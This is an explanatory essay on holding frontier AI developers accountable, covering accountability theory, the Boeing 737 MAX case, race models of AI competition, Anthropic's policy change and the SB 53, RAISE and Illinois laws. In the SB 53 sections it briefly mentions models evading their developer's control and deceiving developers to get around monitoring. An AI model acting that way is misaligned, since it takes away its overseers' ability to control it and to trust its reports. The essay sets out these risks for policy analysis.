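# Holding AI developers accountable without relying on the market, and why legislatures struggle to write the rules

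## What it means to hold an AI developer accountable

Holding an AI developer accountable means making it explain how it builds and releases AI models to someone who can judge the explanation and act on it. This matters most for the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because a model that writes good software might also help an attacker break into a power grid. Those companies mostly decide for themselves how long to test a model, which results count as alarming and whether to delay a release. Competition for customers, investors and staff puts some pressure on them to decide well. Auditors, insurers, courts, government agencies and legislatures can add other kinds of pressure, but people disagree about which of them should hold developers accountable. The US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on AI developer accountability, but Congress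 has not.

### The five parts of accountability

People often use "accountable" loosely, as praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism. A mechanism is an arrangement through which somebody can call an organisation to account, whether or not the organisation is virtuous. This second idea is more useful for AI because an outsider can check whether the mechanism exists.

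The standard definition of accountability as a mechanism comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. He describes a relationship between an actor and a "forum". The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had European officials in mind, but *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) applies the definition to AI, with developers among the actors and a court, a supervisor or an auditor as the forum.

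Under this definition, if a company publishes a hundred pages about its safety tests but no particular body has the job of reading them and asking questions, Bovens would count the pages only as raw material for accountability. He also requires that the company could face a consequence, though the forum need not impose one. Possible consequences include a fine, a veto or a ruined reputation.

Two more parts are worth naming separately. One is the standard against which the forum judges, which *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, lists among the elements of accountability. The other is correction. In *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, the last step of the process includes a change to the actor's decisions, either because the forum orders it or because the actor comes to see the need. For an AI developer, that gives five parts:

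1. A standard of conduct: what the developer ought to have done, such as testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon before releasing it.
2. Information about what the developer in fact did.
3. Someone to judge, with the authority and the expertise to compare the conduct with the standard.
4. A consequence for falling short.
5. A correction, so that the fault does not simply continue.

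A company can face consequences without correcting the problem, for example by paying a fine and continuing to sell the same product. It can also quietly repair the product without anyone paying for the damage.

A single body rarely supplies all five. Bovens cites ombudsmen and public audit offices, which can expose mismanagement but usually have to leave enforcement to a parliament. With AI, an auditor might find the fault, a state attorney general might sue over it, and a legislature might later rewrite the standard, but any of them can let the matter drop. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* calls forums "paper tigers" when they have impressive formal powers but lack the will or ability to use them.

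### A case from aviation

Civil aviation formally has all five parts, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows how they can fail. The aircraft entered service in 2017. Two crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, flight software that pushed the nose down.

The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had a standard but lacked the information to apply it. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond to an unexpected MCAS activation within four seconds. In a simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the problem, and called the condition "catastrophic". Boeing kept that result from the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*.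 Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, so a reader might discount it somewhat, but the central point does not depend on them. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing admitted that its employees had deceived the FAA group that evaluates pilot training, and that the group had settled the training requirements on incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS.

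The FAA was also a weak judge of Boeing's work. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* that Congress had encouraged the agency to hand certification work to the manufacturers' own employees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several instances in which Boeing employees doing the FAA's work failed to alert the agency to possible safety problems. It also reported that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging.

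Boeing faced consequences late, and people still argue over whether they were adequate. Prosecutors charged the company in 2021 but agreed not to take the case to trial in return for a $2.5 billion settlement and three years of compliance with anti-fraud laws (OPB, 2025). In 2024 they concluded that Boeing had broken the deal. The 2025 agreement added a $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million for the victims' families. It also added an outside compliance consultant and required Boeing to spend at least $455 million on its compliance, quality and safety programmes. The trial judge, Reed O'Connor, thought the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but held that he had no authority to reject it. An appeals court upheld his ruling in March 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026).

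Correction went furthest, though all of it came after the 346 deaths. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide until Boeing had made MCAS less powerful and had it read two sensors instead of one. Congress then changed the oversight system. The law described in AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* requires the FAA to directly approve the company employees who do its certification work, and it penalizes anyone who interferes with them.

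The comparison with AI is imperfect because Boeing missed an existing four-second guideline, whereas developers of the most capable AI models write much of the standard for themselves. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that under California's approach, companies design their own risk controls and disclose the evidence behind them because they hold most of the technical expertise, while government bodies verify their claims.

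### Market and non-market discipline

Market discipline is pressure from people who can go elsewhere. Customers can switch to a rival's model, investors can sell their shares, and researchers can resign and join another company. None of them needs legal authority or has to give reasons.

Non-market discipline comes from auditors, courts, agencies and legislatures. A court or agency with the right legal powers can demand an explanation from a developer without being a customer. It can also act for people who never bought the product, such as those harmed when someone else uses it for a cyberattack. Bovens's forum can be inside or outside the market, but the duty to explain is usually much stronger when the law imposes it.

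Some accountability tools rely on both law and the market. The law requires developers to buy a service, and a market determines who supplies it and at what price. For example, a legislature can require developers to carry insurance and let insurers compete on price, so that a developer with poor controls pays more. Audits can work in a similar way. Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something* that under the Illinois law, the AI company hires and pays its own auditor.

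Developers also make promises that no law requires. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House commitment that included independent audits. Duball described the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, but the pledges remained voluntary, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Bovens recognizes that an actor can impose the obligation to give an account on itself, and he mentions voluntary audits as an example. Whether a developer then faces consequences for breaking its promise depends on who is watching and how much they mind.

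### Before harm and after it

Accountability tools also differ in timing. An agency can test a model before its release, when harm is still only a possibility, whereas a court awards damages after an injury has happened.

Bovens calls accountability retrospective by nature, but it can still include checks before release. Only the conduct being judged has to be in the past, and that conduct can be over well before anyone gets hurt. An auditor who reads a developer's test results a week before launch is judging tests the developer has already run. The prospect of a lawsuit can also affect decisions made now, because a developer that expects to pay damages has a reason to be careful. Bovens adds that accountability is also about "prevention and anticipation".

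### Which models, which companies

A law on AI accountability must specify whom it covers. The most influential American definitions are in California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. The full text is available as *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

In ordinary usage, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so California's legislators instead used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. They set the threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later rounds of training that modify an existing model. A computer that performed a quadrillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, so developers use many thousands of chips at once.

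A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. Large frontier developers, whose gross revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties. For instance, they must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrower meaning here than in conversation. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

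- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lost jobs and biased hiring decisions, however many people they affect, and falls in a company's share price. A related term, "critical safety incident", covers the events that developers must report to the state, including a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even if no one is injured, when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

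No official list of the leading developers exists in late 2026, but two recent groupings overlap heavily. Stan lists the signatories of the White House commitment as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, while Duball names xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instead of SpaceX. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) covers the five major developers that have said most about regulation: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Both groupings include only American companies, although Chinese companies also train very capable models.

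### Statutes, agency rules and court judgments

Statutes, agency rules and court judgments are the three main forms of law that bind a developer. A legislature passes statutes, usually in fairly general terms, and only the legislature can amend them. A government agency issues more detailed rules under a power granted by statute, and can revise them without a new vote of the legislature as long as it stays within that power. A court settles a particular dispute by applying statutes, rules and earlier decisions to the facts that the parties prove, and then orders, for example, damages or a penalty. The reasoning of higher courts also guides later cases.

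The Illinois statute requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit" but, as Bullock points out, gives no agency explicit power to define that competence. A draft federal bill that he analyses would instead have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, write rules on auditors' licences and conflicts of interest.

California's law involves all three forms. The legislature set the 10^26 threshold in the statute. The state's Office of Emergency Services may issue regulations that let developers follow a suitable federal reporting regime instead of the state's. If a large developer breaks the law, only the attorney general can ask a court for a civil penalty, of up to $1 million per violation.

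### The main tools

Some tools for holding developers accountable are already law in at least one state, and others are only proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three federal bills and drafts under consideration in December 2026. One would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Another would place government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model. The sanctions below for licensing, government testing and emergency orders follow those proposals, while the sanctions for safety frameworks and incident reports follow California's law.

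| Tool | Who acts | When | On what information | With what sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market discipline | Customers, investors, staff | At any time | Whatever is public, plus what staff know | Lost sales, capital or talent |
| Published safety framework | Developer publishes; attorney general enforces | Before harm, with a yearly review | The developer's own account | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
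| Incident report | Developer reports; state office reviews | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | The developer's account of the event | Civil penalty for failing to report |
| Independent audit | Private auditor | Mostly before harm, at intervals | Internal records and test results | An adverse finding; any penalty depends on the law behind the audit |
| Liability | Court, when an injured person sues | After harm | Evidence from both sides | Damages |
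| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Sets the price before harm, pays claims after it | The insurer's own assessment of the risk | A higher premium or a refusal of cover |
| Government testing and licensing | Agency | Before release | Its own tests, or reports from independent verifiers | Refusal of permission to release |
| Emergency order | Senior official, such as the Commerce Secretary | When a serious danger appears | Test results, incident reports, intelligence | A halt to the model's release or use |

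## Why competition may not make AI developers safe

Market discipline works for many products without any new law. A restaurant that makes people ill, for example, soon loses customers. But market discipline fails for some products, and three of the reasons economists give for this apply to frontier AI. Much of the harm would fall on people who bought nothing, buyers cannot see how safe a model is, and the company that reaches the next big advance first may take most of the reward.

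### Harm to strangers, and safety that buyers cannot see

An externality is a cost that falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. If a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, though neither they nor the hospital may have paid for the model. Unless the law makes the developer pay for some of that harm, it won't affect the developer's accounts or the price of a subscription. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images made with AI without the consent of the people shown, who suffer the psychological and social harm. According to the report, companies have even less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. An attack planned with a model's help could easily be hard to trace, because investigators would have to discover that a model helped, which model it was, and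 whether the attacker would have managed without it.

Competition can also fail to reward safety when customers cannot judge it. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. Used-car buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only what an average one is worth, so owners of good cars stop selling. Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose thorough safety testing adds $10 to the cost of serving each customer, and each customer would pay $15 more for a thoroughly tested model. If customers cannot check how well a model was tested, a rival can skip the testing, make the same claims and save the $10.

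A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes working code, but it is much harder, even for the company that built the model, to find out whether it would help somebody make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge. The company could therefore no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results are in.

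Better information would help buyers judge hidden quality but would do much less about externalities. A buyer who knew everything about two models might still choose the cheaper, more dangerous one, because any harm would probably fall on someone else.

### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, are competing to build the same model, and the winner gets 100. If there is a catastrophe, both companies lose 100, whoever causes it. Each company can be careful or fast.

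If both companies are careful, each wins half the time and the chance of a catastrophe is 5%, so each can expect 0.5 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 45. If both are fast, each still wins half the time, but the chance of a catastrophe rises to 25%, so each can expect only 50 − 25 = 25. If just one is fast, it wins 80% of the time and the chance of a catastrophe is 15%, so the fast company can expect 80 − 15 = 65 and the careful one 20 − 15 = 5.

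| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 5, B gets 65 |
| A is fast | A gets 65, B gets 5 | A gets 25, B gets 25 |

Going fast raises A's payoff from 45 to 65 if B is careful, and from 5 to 25 if B is fast. A gains 20 either way, and the same is true for B. So both go fast and get 25 each, when they could have had 45 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless or confused about the danger, and both would be glad to sign an enforceable agreement to be careful.

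A company gains the extra 20 because going fast adds 30 percentage points to its chance of winning, which is worth 30, and 10 points to the chance of a catastrophe, which subtracts 10. The rival loses 40 because its chance of winning falls by 30 points and it faces the same added risk of catastrophe.

The companies' payoffs in the table don't include harm to the public. Suppose a catastrophe also causes the public a loss of 1,000. When both companies switch from careful to fast, the public's expected loss rises from 50 to 250.

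An expected penalty of more than 20 for going fast would make being careful the better choice. With a penalty of 25, a company with a careful rival gets 40 by going fast and 45 by being careful. With a fast rival, it gets 0 by going fast and 5 by being careful. Both companies therefore choose to be careful, neither pays the penalty, and both are better off than when they raced. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a fine of 50 that a regulator imposes half the time is enough. The damages a company expects to pay in court can have the same effect. But the penalty has to be large compared with the prize. If the 100 in the example stands for $100 billion, the expected penalty must exceed $20 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

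In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield warned that competition could push AI companies to invest too little in safety. They treated this as a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each does better by not holding back. They listed five factors that make cooperation more likely, four of which correspond to numbers in the table. Cooperation is easier when the payoff from mutual caution is above 45, from being careful alone above 5, from going fast alone below 65, and from a mutual race below 25. The fifth factor is trust that the other side will cooperate. Trust alone doesn't help in this example, because going fast has the higher payoff even against a rival that is certain to be careful.

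### More companies, and more computing power

Real companies choose how much to spend on safety, and there are more than two of them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. More speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while more safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model assumes that firms believe being first is enormously valuable and that unsafe AGI might cause a catastrophe.

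In this model, each firm responds to extra rivals by spending a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and the outcome is more likely to be bad. In most markets, by contrast, more competition benefits customers.

When there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI has become negative. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused, so Dziuda explains that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The two-company example can produce the same result if each company would lose 250 in a catastrophe instead of 100. Two fast companies can then each expect to lose 12.5, while a company that slowed down alone would expect to lose 17.5, so both keep racing. Slowing down becomes better for a company only if it would lose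 more than 300 in a catastrophe, because the 10 extra percentage points of danger from racing then outweigh the 30 extra points of winning chance.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are fairly hopeful about commitments. If one firm can convince the others that it will move cautiously, they should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This can't happen in the two-company example, because B goes fast whatever A promises. The difference matters for policy because it determines whether one responsible company can slow the race or will only fall behind.

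They are less hopeful about limiting computing power, a common proposal for slowing AI down. In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, though, it also lowers the risk of catastrophe, because they can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Limiting their resources would therefore delay AGI but could make it more dangerous. With many firms, extra resources raise the risk instead. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. The model also supports the case for a cautious government-sponsored project, which could encourage private firms to be more careful.

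Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to work out how much each force contributes. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make models more capable. Going slower gives safety research time to catch up, so Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept the delay.

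Under a common rule that binds every lab, the answer is r, the monthly discount rate, because the only cost of delay is having to wait for the reward. For a lab racing against others, the answer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds against a rival, and π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner. The first term is N times r because each lab counts only one Nth of the danger that its own speed adds. The second term is the reward for getting ahead. With three labs, Gan uses r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5. A racing lab then accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percentage points, against 0.25 under a common rule. Almost all of the difference comes from the reward for getting ahead.

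In this model, the three labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a common rule would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that his labs would put half their computing power into research. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race. It does not estimate how strong competition actually is, and its figures are not forecasts.

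Gan's comparison of policies is more useful here. If a rule forces every lab to raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the labs respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%. He also finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Rivals may respond to a little restraint by slowing down or speeding up, depending on the size of the prize.

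But competition need not end in a race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms that, unlike companies making a single choice, can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. If either firm's capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when that risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either pattern can last.

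This result is encouraging, but it holds only under demanding conditions. The disaster has to destroy the firms' own profits. The prospect of a disaster that killed thousands of people but left both firms in business would not restrain them. Each firm also has to see what the other is doing. If they can hide new capabilities until release, a firm that abandons restraint builds a larger lead before its rival can react, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

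In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that the advantage of moving first can lead companies to release AI too early, but that a company may also wait to learn from a rival's experiments at no cost to itself. Which effect is stronger depends partly on how much a company gains by being first, and developers of frontier models seem to think they gain a great deal.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

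Anthropic is a good test of the theory because it set out to show that competition could make AI developers safer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped to get companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework that set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

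Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. In the table, this is the outcome where the careful company gets 5. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

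Competition was only part of the explanation. In its announcement, Anthropic also complained that it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It said some safeguards it had planned for future models might be impossible for any single company, citing a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that protecting a model against the most capable states was "currently not possible". A company that wants to loosen its own rules also has an obvious reason to blame its rivals, and Anthropic said the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

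Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make that argument about its own models, it will match or exceed their safety measures before going ahead. The policy contains no promise to delay when a careless competitor is about as advanced as Anthropic, which is when models of the race between developers predict the greatest pressure to hurry.

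Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that safety commitments from any AI lab are worthless. "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" he asks. If Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are right about commitments, the damage goes beyond Anthropic's reputation, because a promise to go slowly can reassure rivals only if they believe it.

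### The companies ask for shared limits

Seven months later, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and warned that commercial incentives could lead to "a race to the bottom". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools such a slowdown would need.

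More specific proposals followed in November. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits that would use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Amodei wrote a second essay with principles for legislation, including evaluators who work inside the companies with the access of an employee, and a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

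The two-company example predicts roughly this behaviour. Companies that won't slow down alone ask for a rule that would slow everyone, because it would raise each company's payoff from 25 to 45. Bueno de Mesquita also concludes that a firm may support regulation because it relieves the pressure to cut safety, even if the firm isn't motivated by public spirit.

AI companies that propose slowing development may also be protecting their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei wrote, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed limit would tend to protect whoever is ahead. Other critics similarly think government intervention could mainly shelter established firms from competition. The proposals are consistent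 with both motives, since a leading company could sincerely fear a catastrophe and also like keeping its lead. Support for a rule that burdened the leader more than its rivals would be better evidence of sincerity.

So far the companies have signed a much weaker agreement, the voluntary White House accord. Besides audits, it covers internal controls and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan notes that it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Its audits could still reduce the danger by making companies work harder on safety, but each company has as much to gain from going faster as it did before.

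### The case for market governance

Tomei, Jain and Franklin, in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), think markets could do much more than this through insurance, audits, procurement (the checks that large organisations make before they buy) and scrutiny by investors. They argue that if developers disclosed their risks in a standard form, insurers and investors could put a price on those risks, and careless companies would pay more for capital. They do not claim that market forces alone would protect the public.

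Demand from business customers is probably the strongest argument that the market can make AI developers safer. A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model has to deal with the complaints when the chatbot gives wrong advice or leaks account details, so it will pay more for a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models this formally, with a developer that invests in safety because it can then charge businesses higher fees for access. Competition between those businesses generally increases safety investment, whereas a race between developers reduces it. But the paper's analysis leaves out catastrophic risk.

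Reputation has had some effect too. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, which Anthropic counts as a success. Anthropic also credits the policy with pushing its staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It put those filters into use in May 2025, at what it considers a reasonable cost. These are Anthropic's own assessments, and the British government was also asking AI companies for safety policies in the autumn of 2023, so competition was not the only pressure on them. Still, Anthropic spent money to protect people who were not its customers when no law required it to, though it later abandoned the promise that could have made it fall behind its competitors.

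*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that competition should lead AI companies to invest in preventing many kinds of accident, but that they neglect catastrophic risks and largely take a "we'll deal with it when we get there" approach. One piece of evidence is that OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, the only group it had dedicated to keeping future superhuman systems safe and under control. This suggests neglect but doesn't prove it, because a company can close a team and move its work elsewhere.

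Markets protect customers better than strangers because customers can take their money elsewhere. A bank that subscribes to a model will ask whether it leaks the bank's data, but has much less reason to ask whether another subscriber could use it to design a pathogen. Bad publicity can hurt a developer whose model harms strangers, but only after somebody has traced the harm back to the developer. Investors look at the losses a company is likely to bear, so an injury to outsiders affects the share price mainly when a court, a regulator or an angry public could make the company pay.

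Government procurement is a partial exception. A government department can refuse to buy from a developer with weak protections against misuse, even if the misuse would come from another customer, because the department answers to the people who might be hurt. The effect depends on how much the developer wants the contract.

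## Published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers

If outsiders can't see how safe a model is, the mildest remedy is to make its developer tell them. California, New York and Illinois have all chosen this approach. Their laws require large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report certain failures to the state. No official has to approve the plan first.

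Legislators left so much to the companies because they faced what Ziosi and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure should at least produce the evidence for better rules later. The approach and its motto, "trust but verify", go back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for Governor Gavin Newsom after he vetoed a stricter bill. An analysis for the California Assembly described the new bill as "very light-touch".

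### What California requires

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first state law aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It applies to every frontier developer, but its requirements are much more demanding for large ones. The copy of the statute in AGORA contains four main reporting duties.

| Document | Who must produce it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
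| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Reviewed yearly; changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public | Before or at a model's release |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
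| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery |

The law's central requirement is a safety framework, in which the developer must describe its approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply when a model reaches them, and the use of outside assessors. The developer must also explain how it protects model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. Two of the topics concern models that the public may never see. The developer must explain how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it handles the risk that such a model evades oversight.

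Each transparency report covers one model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The duty applies only when a model is released, so a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps inside the company, however capable that model is.

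Incident reports can be very short. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This matters because nearly all the information comes from the developer, and SB 53 gives the state no power to run its own tests.

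The penalty clause covers only large developers that fail to publish or report, mislead the public or break their own frameworks. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for those that don't. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold.

Much of the information never reaches the public. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, as long as they describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated report on incidents each year, so voters will be able to learn that incidents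 happened but not which developers were involved.

### What New York and Illinois do differently

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 take effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* groups them with SB 53 because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

New York requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). New York also requires them to register with the state and caps fines for a first violation at $1 million. Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Its law also restricts what the state may do with developers' assessments of their internal models. Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticise this restriction in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* because those assessments may be the most likely source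 of information about threats to national security. California allows officials to share incident reports with the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries.

The three laws are similar partly because of what could pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that stricter state bills failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" succeeded. In the preamble to SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The law's main contribution was to make the practice compulsory and to let the attorney general sue developers that broke their promises.

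### A standard the developer writes for itself

xAI's first framework under the law shows the weakness of this arrangement. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect. It sorts the risks into two broad categories, malicious use and loss of control, and promises thresholds and metrics for them. xAI itself states in the document that it complies with the Act. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how a developer "approaches" each of ten topics but sets no minimum for what the approach must achieve, so a few sentences on each would arguably be enough.

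*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Anthropic was the only company to document anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

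Under one of the criteria, a company with a precise framework would first state how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It would then pair measurements of a model's dangerous abilities with measurements of its safeguards. If the abilities reach a certain level, the safeguards must reach a matching level, and if they can't, the company pauses. Every company scored below 25% on stating the risk it would accept. Most used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

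Stelling and colleagues checked only whether a commitment was present on paper, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the commitment was good or whether staff kept it. They concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that combined the best existing practices of its peers would have scored 51%, so immature science can't explain all of the low scores. SB 53 gives a company that scored 18% no particular reason to move towards 51%.

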